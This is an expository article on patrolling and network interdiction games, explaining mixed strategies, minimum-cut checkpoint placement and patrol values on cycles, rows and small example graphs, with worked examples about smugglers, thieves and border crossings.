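# Patrolling and interdiction on graphs: what a defender should guard, and when

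## How these games are set up

Patrolling and interdiction games are mathematical models of a contest over a network, such as a road system, an airport or the rooms of a museum. A defender guards the network, and an attacker tries to cross it, evade capture in it or damage something in it. The models belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and to operations research, which applies mathematics to planning practical operations.

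Among the people with this problem, Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, list guards in art galleries, police in a city with jewellery shops, air marshals on an airline's routes and inspectors in a container yard. Much of the older mathematics of police patrols takes the crime rate of each district as given and works out how to spread the officers. That is often reasonable in the short term. It fails against a thief who studies the patrols and goes where they are not, because his plan then depends on the defender's and hers on his. (The convention in this literature is that the defender is "she" and the attacker "he".)

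### Places, times and walks

The network consists of nodes (places) and edges (direct connections between places). Time passes in steps, and the number of steps is the game's horizon. At each step a player either stays put or follows an edge to a neighbouring node. The resulting sequence of nodes, from the first step to the last, is a walk, which is a complete plan of movement. In the basic version both players choose their walks before the game begins and learn nothing about each other during it. In other versions one or both players can watch the other, and a plan must then include reactions to what the player sees.

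A time-expanded graph has a separate point for each place at each time. For example, a corridor might have three rooms, A, B and C, with one door between A and B and another between B and C. If the game lasts three time steps, the graph has three columns from left to right, one per step, and each column lists all three rooms, so B at step 2 and B at step 3 are different points. Arrows connect each point to the points in the next column that a player can reach in one step. They run from A to A and B, from B to all three rooms, and from C to B and C. Every walk in the corridor is a path through the graph from left to right.

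The time-expanded graph grows much more slowly than the number of walks it represents. The corridor allows 17 walks in three steps and 8,119 in ten, but the graph for ten steps needs only 30 points and 63 arrows. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) uses this compact representation to define a general class of security games in which each player picks a path through a time-expanded graph and the payoff depends on how close the two paths come.

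Each pair of walks has a payoff. In the simplest case it is 1 if the defender intercepts the attacker and 0 if she does not, so its average over random choices is the probability of interception. The defender tries to maximize this probability and the attacker tries to minimize it. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses.

### Two doors and one guard

Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. An attacker will try one door, once. If the guard always stands at the front, an attacker who knows this will get in through the back. Switching doors on alternate nights is no better, because an attacker who has watched for a week can work out the pattern. Any fixed plan has zero probability of intercepting an attacker who has discovered it.

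Suppose she now tosses a fair coin each night to choose a door. Whichever door he tries, she is there half the time, even if he knows about the coin. This is a mixed strategy, a random choice among plans with stated probabilities. A best response is the plan that does best against a given strategy of the other side. If she guards the front door 60 per cent of the time and the back door 40 per cent, his best response is the back door, and she catches him only 40 per cent of the time.

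If he also tosses a fair coin, she catches him half the time wherever she stands. She can guarantee that she catches him with probability at least 1/2, and he can hold that probability to at most 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2. The two coin tosses form an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

The odds are equal here because the doors are symmetric, but in general they need not be. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) works through a wartime case in which an enemy chooses whether to use a device and the other side chooses whether to use a countermeasure, which is a handicap when the device is off. With the book's numbers, the safest mixture for the enemy is to use the device a quarter of the time, and for the other side to use the countermeasure half the time. Both sides must mix at random, since an alert opponent can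 exploit any pattern.

Two such guarantees always meet. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the most that one side can guarantee in a zero-sum game with finitely many plans equals the least to which the other side can hold it, provided both may randomise. If $P(x,y)$ is the probability of interception when the defender uses mixed strategy $x$ and the attacker uses $y$, then

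$$\max_x \min_y P(x,y) = \min_y \max_x P(x,y) = V,$$

and $V$ is the value. The left-hand side describes a defender who must settle on her probabilities first and face an attacker who knows them. Since it equals the right-hand side, such commitment costs her nothing in a zero-sum game, so long as he cannot also see how the coin fell. Something close to this survives when time and space are continuous: in the patrolling games of *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* (2016) a value still exists and the defender has a strategy that achieves it, though the attacker may only be able to come as near to it as he likes.

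The corridor game contains the two-door game. The defender starts in A and the attacker in C, and the attacker wins if they are never in the same room at the same step. If he moves into B at step 2, she can meet him there, so he does better to stay in C while she moves to B. At step 3 he can enter B or stay in C, and she can wait in B or go on to C. She has to guess which room he will be in, so the value of the game is 1/2.

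This result depends on whether meeting in a doorway counts as interception. When he leaves C for B just as she leaves B for C, they pass through the same door, and he escapes if only sharing a room counts. If meeting in the doorway also counts, she can walk A, B, C and catch him whatever he does, which raises the value from 1/2 to 1. Černý and colleagues let the modeller choose whether to count a shared node, a shared edge or mere nearness as interception.

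They also distinguish an all-or-nothing payoff from an additive one in which every meeting counts. They illustrate this with traffic policing, where a speeding driver can collect several fines but the police take a drunk driver off the road the first time they catch him. The difference changes how the attacker should move. Suppose he passes two forks in a row, each with an upper and a lower branch, and the defender guards the same level at both. Her equilibrium strategy is to pick the level with equal odds. If every meeting counts, he expects one meeting whatever he does. If one meeting ends the game, switching levels guarantees capture, while keeping to one level gets him through half the time. So he should toss a coin once to choose a level and keep to it. Tossing separately at each fork would raise his chance of capture from 1/2 to 3/4.

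If the attacker goes up at the first fork and does not meet the defender, he knows she is on the lower level and should go up again. A plan in these games is therefore a whole walk, because an attacker can do worse if he chooses at each junction by fixed odds that ignore his route so far.

### Three families

The games differ in what the attacker wants and in which players move. In a pursuit-evasion game, such as the corridor game above, both players move, and the attacker wants only to avoid capture until the game ends.

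In a patrolling game, the attacker needs to spend *m* consecutive periods undisturbed at a node, where *m* is the attack duration, such as the time it takes to cut a painting from its frame or set a bomb. Alpern and colleagues define his plan as a node *i* and an interval *I* of *m* periods. The defender's plan is a walk *w*, and she wins if *w(t)* = *i* at some time *t* in *I*. The attacker appears at his node without having to walk there. When *m* is 1, the value of the game on a network of *n* nodes is 1/*n*, whatever its edges, so it is 1/3 in the three-room corridor. The defender can guarantee a 1/*n* chance of catching the attacker by picking a node at random and waiting there, and he can limit her to that chance by attacking a random node at a fixed time.

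A practical objection to this model is that it assumes an attack, though on most nights nobody attacks. Alpern and colleagues answer that patrolling only makes sense on the assumption that an attack will come. They add, more carefully, that the real game is one of deterrence, in which the defender needs only to make an attack less attractive than one on some other museum or airport. That larger game is not zero-sum, but they argue that the zero-sum game inside it is the key to solving it. The argument is sound for the patrol schedule, but it leaves open how much patrolling is enough, since that depends on what the attacker could gain elsewhere.

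In an interdiction game, the attacker travels from a start to a goal, and the defender sets up a checkpoint to catch him on the way. If he must get from C to A in the corridor, she stands in B and the value is 1. In a larger network, she looks for the minimum cut, the smallest set of nodes or edges that every route must cross. In the classical form, only the attacker walks, and the defender can block any edge. Černý and colleagues object that such a defender is "teleporting", which poorly describes a ranger who has to reach the poacher on foot. They object to most security games for the same reason, since the attacker in those games jumps straight to his target.

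They solve this by making both players walk in every family, which needs only small additions to the time-expanded graph. For an attack with a set-up time, they give each target a series of extra waiting points to track how long the attacker has been at work there. For an escape, they add an exit that only the attacker can enter. In every family, interception then means that the two paths come too close.

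### Where the models came from

The oldest strand of this research is about hunting submarines. Early search theory, as *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) describes it, took the probabilities of the target's position as known and dealt with how best to spread the search effort. Submarines were then slow compared with the forces looking for them, so the searcher's plan mattered most. As submarines became more mobile, researchers had more reason to treat the target as an opponent who makes his own choices.

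Morse and Kimball had already done so in work they first published in classified form just after the war. In one of their problems, a submarine tries to get through a channel while a plane flies a barrier patrol across it, at a place that can change from day to day. The submarine can travel only a distance *a* under water, where the plane cannot find it. If the plane always patrolled the narrowest part, where it searches best, the submarine would dive there. The solution spreads the patrols over a stretch longer than *a*, with the frequency at each point inversely proportional to the chance of spotting a surfaced submarine there. The plane therefore patrols more often where detection is less likely, but skips points where the chance falls below a cut-off. If the chance of detection is the same number *p* along the whole length *L* of the channel, the plane finds the submarine with probability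 *p*(1 − *a*/*L*).

Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit in continuous space in his book *Differential Games* (1965). In one of his problems, a princess and a monster are in a dark circular arena, where neither can see the other until they are close. The payoff is the time until the monster finds the princess.

Interdiction grew out of transport problems. Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, asked which link an interdicting force should attack. If the enemy has unlimited trains, the best target is the link whose loss most reduces the number that can run. If trains are scarce, it is the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes. The interdicting force is the defender in this game because it is trying to stop traffic, even though it attacks the railway. Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, gave a method for a certain class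 of networks that finds which *n* edges to remove to reduce the maximum flow most. This version has no enemy, and its stated use was to judge how badly repairs or accidents might disrupt a road system.

Torrence Parsons gave the first mathematical formulation of pursuit on graphs in 1976. According to Fomin and Thilikos (2008), the inspiration was an article in a cavers' journal about finding an explorer lost in a dark cave system. Parsons wanted to know how many searchers it takes to be certain of finding the explorer. This question involves no probabilities, unlike the question of how likely a single defender is to succeed.

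In 2011, Alpern and colleagues combined several of these ideas. Their patroller moves over a network, like the searcher in a search game. Her opponent chooses when and where to attack, and she must catch him before he finishes. Earlier models of randomised guarding, some already in use at real sites, had the defender commit first and did not treat the contest as zero-sum. The zero-sum version is simple to state but hard to solve. Alpern and colleagues found exact values only for special kinds of network, and *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) notes that a solution for nodes in a single row came only in 2016 and was very complicated.

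## Guarding the passages an attacker must use

*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) gives an exact and fairly simple solution, on any network, to an interdiction game with a single checkpoint. An attacker picks a route from a start to a goal, and a defender picks one edge to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice. If the attacker crosses the inspected edge, the defender detects him with a known probability, which can differ from edge to edge. Otherwise he gets through. The defender is a simplified model of American and allied forces trying to stop drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

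The game is enormous when written out in full. In *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) count about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> routes without a loop in a network of 20 places with a direct road between every pair. Washburn and Wood showed that the game can be solved without listing these routes.

### From routes to a cut

Let $x_e$ be the probability that the defender inspects edge $e$, and $p_e$ the probability that she detects the attacker if he crosses $e$ while she is there. She inspects only one edge, so she can never be at two points of his route on the same night, and the chances along a route $R$ simply add:

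$$P(\text{detection on } R) = \sum_{e \in R} x_e\, p_e .$$

An attacker who knows her probabilities takes the route with the smallest sum. She therefore wants to make the smallest sum, $v$, as large as possible:

$$\max\ v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e \in R} x_e\, p_e \ge v \ \text{ for every route } R, \qquad \sum_e x_e = 1, \qquad x_e \ge 0 .$$

This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. It has one constraint per route, which is far too many, but a change of variable brings out a familiar problem. Put $w_e = x_e p_e / v$. The weights $w_e$ on every route must now add up to at least 1, and since $x_e = v\,w_e/p_e$, the condition that her probabilities sum to 1 becomes $\sum_e w_e/p_e = 1/v$. Making $v$ large is the same as making $1/v$ small, so she has to solve

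$$\min \sum_e \frac{1}{p_e}\, w_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e \in R} w_e \ge 1 \ \text{ for every route } R, \qquad w_e \ge 0 .$$

Every linear programme has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here is a maximum-flow problem: send as much as possible from start to goal when edge $e$ can carry at most $1/p_e$. By a classical theorem of Ford and Fulkerson, the largest flow equals the capacity of the cheapest cut. An optimal solution therefore sets $w_e = 1$ on the edges of a minimum cut and 0 everywhere else. If $C$ is the sum of $1/p_e$ over that cut, then

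$$v = \frac{1}{C}, \qquad x_e = \frac{1/p_e}{C} \ \text{ for each edge of the cut.}$$

Neither side can improve on this. Every route crosses the cut, and the defender catches the attacker with probability $x_e p_e = 1/C$ at whichever cut edge he uses. The attacker can split the maximum flow into routes and choose each route with probability proportional to its flow. He then crosses edge $e$ with probability at most $(1/p_e)/C$, so inspecting any edge catches him with probability at most $1/C$.

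Within the cut, the defender spends more time on edges where she is less likely to detect the attacker. Morse and Kimball's plane likewise patrolled most often where it was least likely to spot a submarine. An edge where the defender can never detect the attacker has infinite capacity, so no cut worth guarding contains one. If detection is certain on every edge, $C$ is the number of edges in the smallest cut, which is why the guard with two doors had a 1/2 chance of detection.

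### A smuggler, a ferry and a bridge

Suppose a smuggler has to cross a river into a town by ferry or bridge, then leave by one of five roads. An inspection finds him half the time at the ferry and always at the bridge or on a road. The two crossings form a cut with capacity 1/0.5 + 1/1 = 3, and the five roads form a cut with capacity 5. The crossings have the smaller capacity, so the defender makes 2/3 of her inspections at the ferry and 1/3 at the bridge. The value of the game, which is the probability that she catches him, is 1/3.

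| Her plan | Catches him if he takes the ferry | Catches him if he takes the bridge | She can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the bridge | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ferry and bridge equally | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ferry 2/3, bridge 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each road 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The smuggler can limit the defender's chance of catching him to 1/3 by taking the ferry two times in three and then choosing a road at random. Inspecting a road would catch him only one time in five, even though the inspectors there never miss.

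The weak checkpoint is worth guarding only if its inspectors are likely enough to find the attacker. If the ferry inspectors find him with probability $p$, the crossings have capacity $1/p + 1$, which equals 5 when $p$ is 1/4. When $p$ is just above 1/4, the defender should spend nearly 80 per cent of her inspections at the ferry. When it is just below 1/4, she should guard the roads and leave the river unguarded. Her best plan therefore changes abruptly at $p = 1/4$, although the value changes continuously and equals 1/5 there.

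*Network Disconnection Games* (Baïou and Barahona, 2016) solves the reverse problem, in which the attacker wants to stop traffic. He occupies every edge of some cut, and the defender inspects one edge to try to find him. She gives each edge length $1/p_e$ and finds the shortest route from start to goal, rather than the minimum cut. She inspects the route's edges in proportion to their lengths, and the value of the game is 1 divided by the length of the route. On the smuggler's map, the shortest route is the bridge plus any one road, with length 2. She divides her time equally between them and catches the attacker half the time, because he must either hold both crossings or close all five roads.

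### When the attacker sees the roadblock

Much of the interdiction literature deals with a different game, which needs no probabilities. The defender removes edges, and the attacker sees which ones are gone before he sets out. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) describes the standard form, in which she removes at most a fixed number of edges and he then finds the least-cost path through the rest. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) mentions a dynamic version in which he watches her moves and adjusts his path at every node.

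In the smuggler example, closing only the bridge in full view doesn't stop the smuggler, because he takes the ferry. Closing both crossings always stops him. Choosing at random which one to close doesn't help the defender, because the smuggler sees her choice before he picks a route.

Randomising can help the defender a lot when the attacker is moving goods in bulk. Suppose his goods converge on a river with $k+1$ bridges, each wide enough for the whole load, and she can close $k$ of them. If he sees which bridge is still open, he sends everything over it. If he has to commit the goods first and she leaves one bridge open at random, only $1/(k+1)$ of them get across on average. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, prove that on any network, randomising can reduce the average amount that gets through by at most this factor of $k+1$.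 They also show that randomising lets her do as well as if she had known his shipping plan before choosing.

When the defender hides her choice, her best mixture can still be hard to compute. If she removes one edge, Bertsimas and colleagues find the best mixture with a linear programme. If she removes two or more, and the attacker cannot re-route goods already on their way, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

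### More than one checkpoint

The whole derivation assumes that the defender makes a single inspection, which lets the chances of catching the attacker on each edge of a route add. Washburn and Wood also studied versions with several defenders or several attackers. In the simplest extension, $k$ teams inspect $k$ different edges. As long as no edge of the minimum cut would need more than one team, the same rule applies, and the defender inspects each edge of the cut $k$ times as often and catches the attacker with probability $k/C$.

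On the smuggler's map, a second team does not double the chance of capture, because doubling would require 4/3 of a team at the ferry. The defender's best plan is to keep one team at the ferry every night and send the other to the bridge with probability 4/9 and to a random road with probability 5/9. If the smuggler takes the bridge, she catches him there with probability 4/9 and on his road with probability 1/9. If he takes the ferry, he gets past the first team half the time, and the second team then catches him on his road with probability 1/9. Either way the chance of capture is 5/9, less than the 2/3 that doubling would give, and her teams are spread over two cuts.

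Jain and colleagues met this difficulty in Mumbai, where police began scheduling road checkpoints after the 2008 attacks. Their attacker can start from several places and choose among targets of different value. An earlier approximate method, RANGER, assigned each road a checkpoint probability and added these up along each route. Jain and colleagues tested it on a small example in which three parallel streets lead to a square and one street leads on from there. RANGER covers each parallel street with probability 3/5 and the last street with probability 1/5, which uses two checkpoints. Adding the probabilities gives a 4/5 chance that an attacker who goes all the way meets a checkpoint. But if the defender places exactly two checkpoints every night, both sometimes fall on the attacker's route, and the sum counts those nights twice. Counting the six possible placements gives 11/15. (Jain and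 colleagues put the figure at no more than 3/5, which is too low, but the error they identify is real.) As the value of the far target grows, the defender's loss from such plans grows without limit.

The defender in the example can catch the attacker with probability 4/5 if the number of checkpoints can vary from night to night. She covers all three parallel streets at once with probability 3/5, the last street alone with probability 1/5, and nothing on the remaining nights. This gives each street the coverage in RANGER's solution and still uses two checkpoints on average. The probability of catching him reaches 4/5 because she never puts two checkpoints on the same route.

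*Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) generalizes this. It gives two conditions that together guarantee the existence of a random set of edges that covers every edge with a prescribed probability and meets every route with at least a prescribed probability. First, the probability required for a route must not exceed the sum of the probabilities on its edges. Second, if two routes cross, swapping the parts after the crossing must leave the sum of their required probabilities unchanged. The proof builds the random set in steps. Each step takes the first edges that still need coverage, assigns as much probability as the requirements allow to inspecting them together, and subtracts what this achieves from the remaining requirements.

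They need the result for a game in which the attacker sends a flow of goods over edges of limited capacity and pays to transport it, while the defender pays for each edge she inspects and can inspect as many as she likes. If goods are worth $g$ per unit on arrival and a route costs $b$ per unit, she must intercept at least a share $1 - b/g$ of what he sends along it to remove his profit. Cheap routes therefore need more inspection than expensive ones. In equilibrium she may inspect several edges of one route, and her inspections are no longer confined to a single cut. Dahan and colleagues nevertheless compute an equilibrium efficiently. They first find the flow and the inspection probabilities from a minimum-cost circulation, a standard network-flow problem, and then build the random sets of edges to inspect. The number of teams she needs varies, which suits an agency that can hire inspectors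 by the day better than a police station with a fixed roster.

In an earlier and more restricted version, *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, Dahan and Amin (2016) could still derive an equilibrium from a maximum flow and a minimum cut. One player ships the flow at the lowest possible cost, and the other disrupts edges of the cut. The shipper is a lawful operator and the disrupter an aggressor, but the mathematics does not depend on who is in the right. In *Strategic Network Interdiction*, Hong and Wooders (2010) model an agency that blocks edges of its own network, so every blockage also disrupts traffic it wants to keep moving.

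A defender can also inspect only a fraction of what passes. In *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003), the operator of a computer network samples a fraction of the packets on some links, within a fixed budget, while an intruder chooses a path for his packet. When the fractions are small, the chance of detecting the packet is nearly the sum of the chances on the links of its path, as with one inspector. If sampling a link uses budget in proportion to its traffic, traffic replaces $1/p_e$ in the derivation, and the operator should sample all links in the cut with the least traffic at the same rate.

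### Unknown starts, fines and long campaigns

Washburn and Wood also solved cases in which the defender does not know the attacker's start or destination. If he may choose among several starts, the usual method is to add an artificial start and join it to each real one by an edge that she cannot inspect. The cut then has to separate all the starts from the goal. For example, if the smuggler might already be in the town, guarding the river is useless and the value drops from 1/3 to 1/5. If chance picks his start with probabilities she knows, she takes the smallest detection sum on any route from each start and maximises the average of these sums, weighted by those probabilities. This is still a linear programme.

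The rule also lets the defender appear on any edge. Černý and colleagues object to this "teleporting", but it suits a checkpoint set up by van each morning.

In the original game, the attacker gains nothing by changing his route along the way, because detection ends the game and, until then, he is in the situation he planned for. He can gain from adapting if detection only means a fine and he may then travel on. *Adaptivity in Network Interdiction* (Bahamondes, Correa Haeussler and colleagues, 2017) studies this case for fare evasion and smuggling, with a single checkpoint and an attacker who weighs travel time against the fine. Once he has paid, he knows that the rest of the network is clear, so he takes the quickest way on. If he instead fixes his whole route in advance, his expected total of travel time and fine is at most a third higher than under the best adaptive plan. The defender's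 plan that maximizes this total can be approximated as closely as desired, but finding the plan that collects the most in fines is NP-hard.

All these attackers choose their best route. *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, by Mai, Bose and colleagues, considers an attacker who doesn't always do so. The minimum-cut plan still catches him with probability at least $1/C$, but a defender who knew his habits might catch him more often.

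Washburn and Wood's attacker crosses only once, whereas *Continuous Network Interdiction* (Washburn, 2006) models campaigns with no beginning or end, such as one in which the attacker keeps planting bombs on roads and the defender keeps sweeping them. If traffic sets off the bombs on a road at rate $d$, sweepers remove them at rate $h$ and other causes remove them at rate $t$, then traffic hits a share $d/(d+h+t)$ of them. Even if sweepers remove bombs as fast as traffic sets them off, traffic still hits about half of them when $t$ is small. The defender should divide her sweepers to protect the most exposed road as well as possible, and she can do this without knowing how many bombs the attacker has. Washburn takes the traffic on each road as fixed, so the attacker needs no route, the network reduces to a list of roads, and cuts play no part in the answer.

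## Guarding places that take time to attack

A thief who needs ten minutes at a display case is easier to catch than a smuggler passing a checkpoint. The smuggler can be caught only at the moment he passes, but a guard who is elsewhere when the theft starts can still arrive before it ends. The defender has this advantage in the patrolling game of Alpern and colleagues, where the attacker cannot see her and needs $m$ undisturbed periods at one of $n$ equally valuable nodes.

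The game has two versions. In the one-off version, the patroller walks for $T$ periods and can end anywhere. In the periodic version, she repeats a walk of $T$ periods for ever, so it must end at or next to the node where it began, and an attack can run from one round into the next. The periodic version is never better for her, because she has fewer walks to choose from and the attacker has more times to attack.

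In both versions the value $V$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n} \le V \le \frac{m}{n}.$$

The defender can guarantee an interception probability of $1/n$ by waiting at a random node, as she can when $m$ is 1. The attacker can keep that probability to at most $m/n$ by choosing an interval of $m$ periods in advance and attacking a random node during it. She can visit at most $m$ nodes in that time, and each is his target with probability $1/n$.

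She reaches the upper bound in the one-off game if the network has a cycle that passes through every node exactly once. She starts at a random node and follows the cycle repeatedly. During any attack she visits $m$ successive nodes, and because her start was random, his node is among them with probability $m/n$. In a ring of ten galleries with attacks of three periods, she catches him three times in ten. Her start must be random because if he knew where she was, he would attack a node just after she had passed it.

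In the periodic game the same patrol works if $T$ is a multiple of $n$. Otherwise the patroller has to waste time to get back on schedule, so a larger $T$ can be worse for her than a smaller one. On a ring of four rooms with two-period attacks, the value is 5/12 when $T$ is 3, 1/2 when $T$ is 4 and 9/20 when $T$ is 5. The loss shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

Once a building has one such cycle, more corridors do not help her, because $m/n$ is already the most she can get. Alpern and colleagues conclude that architects should include one full circuit but need not add a second.

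### Independent places and covering patrols

Where there is no full circuit, the attacker can exploit places that the patroller cannot all reach in one trip. Two nodes are independent if no single walk can catch attacks on both during the same interval. In the one-off game, this means they are at least $m$ steps apart. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the size of the largest set of mutually independent nodes. If the attacker fixes an interval and attacks a random node in this set, any walk catches at most one of the $\mathcal{I}$ possible attacks.

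The defender answers with walks that return to each of their nodes often enough to catch every attack there. When $m$ is 2, pacing between two neighbouring rooms is a walk of this kind. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be the smallest number of such walks that between them visit every node. If she picks one of them at random, she is on a walk that protects his target with probability at least $1/\mathcal{J}$. Therefore

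$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{J}} \le V \le \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}},$$

and the game is solved whenever the two numbers agree. In a corridor of seven rooms with two-period attacks, rooms 1, 3, 5 and 7 are independent. Four pacing walks, on the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 6–7, cover every room. The value is 1/4.

Another bound applies to bipartite networks, whose nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. The defender cannot move between nodes in the larger group, which has $b$ nodes, without passing through the smaller one, so if $m$ is even, she visits at most $m/2$ of them in $m$ periods. The attacker can therefore limit her chance of catching him to $m/(2b)$ by attacking a random node in the larger group. If $m$ is odd, he gets the same bound by also tossing a coin to decide whether to start one period later. If every node in one group connects to every node in the other, she can achieve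 $m/(2b)$ in the one-off game by visiting the larger group every second period.

A building with five wings that open only onto a lobby is a network of this type. If an attack takes four periods, the patroller visits two wings in that time, so the value is 2/5. Adding four doors to link the wings in a chain would create a circuit of all six places and raise the value to 4/6.

In the same building, she should not divide her time equally among the six places. With the best patrol, she spends half her time in the lobby, which the attacker leaves alone, and a tenth in each wing. Passing through the lobby is enough to protect it.

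### A kite with a tail

A five-node example shows that the two versions of the game differ. The graph is a kite with four corners (top, left, right and bottom) and a tail. Its edges are the kite's four sides, the spar from top to bottom, and a link from the bottom to the tail. An attack takes three periods and $T = 3$, so an attack lasts the whole game.

In the periodic game, a walk must return to its start. The left corner, the right corner and the tail are all two steps apart, so no walk can visit two of them and return within three periods. An attacker who picks one of the three at random is therefore caught with probability at most 1/3. The defender can guarantee 1/3 by picking one of three edges at random (top–left, top–right or bottom–tail) and pacing along it, so the value is 1/3.

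In the one-off game she need not return, and the value rises to 3/5. The upper bound is $m/n$, which the attacker enforces by choosing among the five nodes at random. She matches it with four walks:

| Her walk | Probability | Top | Left | Right | Bottom | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, top, right | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | | |
| Left, bottom, tail | 1/5 | | 1/5 | | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Right, bottom, tail | 1/5 | | | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
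| Top, bottom, tail | 1/5 | 1/5 | | | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Chance of catching him | | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Without the spar, the last walk is impossible and the value drops to 1/2. The top and the tail are then three steps apart, and the attacker can choose between them with equal probability.

If an attack takes at least three periods, the attacker never needs to attack the bottom of the kite, or any other node next to a dead end, because attacking the dead end is at least as good for him whatever a sensible defender does. In the kite, the dead end is the tail, and its only neighbour is the bottom. A sensible defender never stays at the tail for three periods in a row, because she could spend the middle one at the bottom and still catch every attack on the tail. So any three successive periods that include a visit to the tail also include one to the bottom, and a walk that catches an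 attack at the tail would also have caught an attack at the bottom over the same periods.

In the one-off game, the uniform attack, which includes the bottom, is still optimal, but the attacker does equally well if he moves the bottom's share to the tail. The defender should therefore plan her visits to the dead ends and need not plan separate visits to the nodes beside them.

### Rows and borders

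Many borders can be treated as a row of crossing points, such as mountain passes or the checkpoints of the Berlin Wall. *Patrolling a Border* (Papadaki, Alpern and colleagues, 2016) solves the one-off game for a row of any length and any attack duration. It shows that the obvious patrol, back and forth from one end to the other, is best only for short rows.

Alpern had seen the problem at his daughter's swimming lesson. The teacher took seven children from the poolside one at a time, working back and forth along the line, so his daughter, at the end, got half as many turns as the child beside her. A defender who patrols a line of $n$ places this way returns to each end only every $2(n-1)$ periods, so an attack that starts there just after she leaves has that long to finish.

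If a round trip along a row of $n$ nodes takes no more than $m$ periods, the duration of an attack, the patroller catches every attack. For longer rows, up to $m+1$ nodes, going back and forth from a random starting point is still optimal and catches the attacker with probability $m/(2(n-1))$. The attacker can keep the probability from being any higher by attacking one of the two ends at random. In rows of more than $m+1$ nodes, the patroller has to give the ends extra protection. With seven nodes and two-period attacks, Papadaki and colleagues have her patrol the whole row with probability 3/4 and go back and forth between the last two nodes at each end with probability 1/8.

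| Node attacked | Chance of catching him by going back and forth | Chance with pacing at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 or 6 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The pacing raises her guarantee from 1/6 to 1/4. Nodes 2 and 6 get more protection than they need, for the same reason the bottom of the kite did. The four pacing walks described earlier also guarantee 1/4, so she can choose whichever schedule is easier to run. Timing may matter to the attacker too. In one version of the game on a row of six nodes, he does better when his choice of node depends on when he attacks.

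*Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2018) solves the game on a row of nodes for a defender who must return to her start, when attacks take two periods. If her round has an even number of periods, having to return does not lower the value. In an odd round, a defender who paces between two nodes has to stay at one of them for two periods in a row, which leaves the other empty just long enough for an attack. With seven nodes and a round of three periods, the value falls from 1/4 to 5/21. With any round of four periods or more, it returns to 1/4, because she can arrange to make the repeated stays mostly at the nodes that need them.

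They also studied larger teams. On any network, $k$ defenders do at most $k$ times as well as one, because a single defender could copy a random member of the team. On a row with two-period attacks, the team reaches this maximum if it has at most half as many members as there are nodes. The defenders patrol separate pairs of nodes, so no two of them intercept the same attack. Three defenders on the row of seven with a three-period round catch the attacker with probability 5/7. By contrast, adding a second inspection team against the smuggler less than doubled the first team's result, because one route could take him past both.

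### Two-period attacks on any network

The covering and independence bounds often differ. Suppose three of five rooms form a triangle, the other two are joined to each other, and a few more doors connect the pair to the triangle. The largest independent set has two rooms, but the defender needs three pacing walks to cover every room, so the bounds place the value between 1/3 and 1/2.

For two-period attacks and an even round, Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki close the gap on every network by giving the edges fractional weights. They choose the weights so that those of the edges at each node add up to at least 1 and the total over all edges, $c$, is as small as possible. The defender picks an edge with probability equal to its weight divided by $c$ and paces back and forth along it. Whichever node the attacker chooses, the defender is pacing along one of its edges with probability at least $1/c$.

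To find the attacker's strategy, we give each node a nonnegative weight so that the two ends of every edge add up to at most 1, and make the total as large as possible. This problem is the linear programming dual of the defender's, like the flow and the cut in the interdiction game, so the largest total is also $c$. The attacker fixes an interval and attacks each node with probability equal to its weight divided by $c$. In two periods the defender can visit only the two ends of one edge, or one node twice, so she catches him with probability at most $1/c$. Therefore $V = 1/c$.

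In the five-room example, the edge inside the pair gets weight 1 and each side of the triangle gets 1/2, so $c$ is 5/2. The defender paces in the pair with probability 2/5 and along each side of the triangle with probability 1/5. This protects every room with probability 2/5, and she can't do better if the attacker chooses a room at random. The calculation needs only one number per edge or per node, so it stays easy on large networks. No comparable formula covers longer attacks, because pacing along a single edge is no longer enough.

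### Roads and pipelines

A saboteur can attack a pipeline anywhere along its length. In the continuous version of the game, the network is made of roads with lengths, the defender moves at speed 1, and an attack at any point takes time $m$. If the total length is $L$, the attacker can limit the chance of interception to $m/L$ by choosing a point uniformly at random, since the defender covers at most a length $m$ during the attack. She can achieve $m/L$ if some round trip travels every road exactly once, and the simplest example is a ring road. On a single straight road, the value is only $m/(L+m)$ for attacks that take no longer than driving its length, because the two ends are hard to guard, as they are in a row of nodes.

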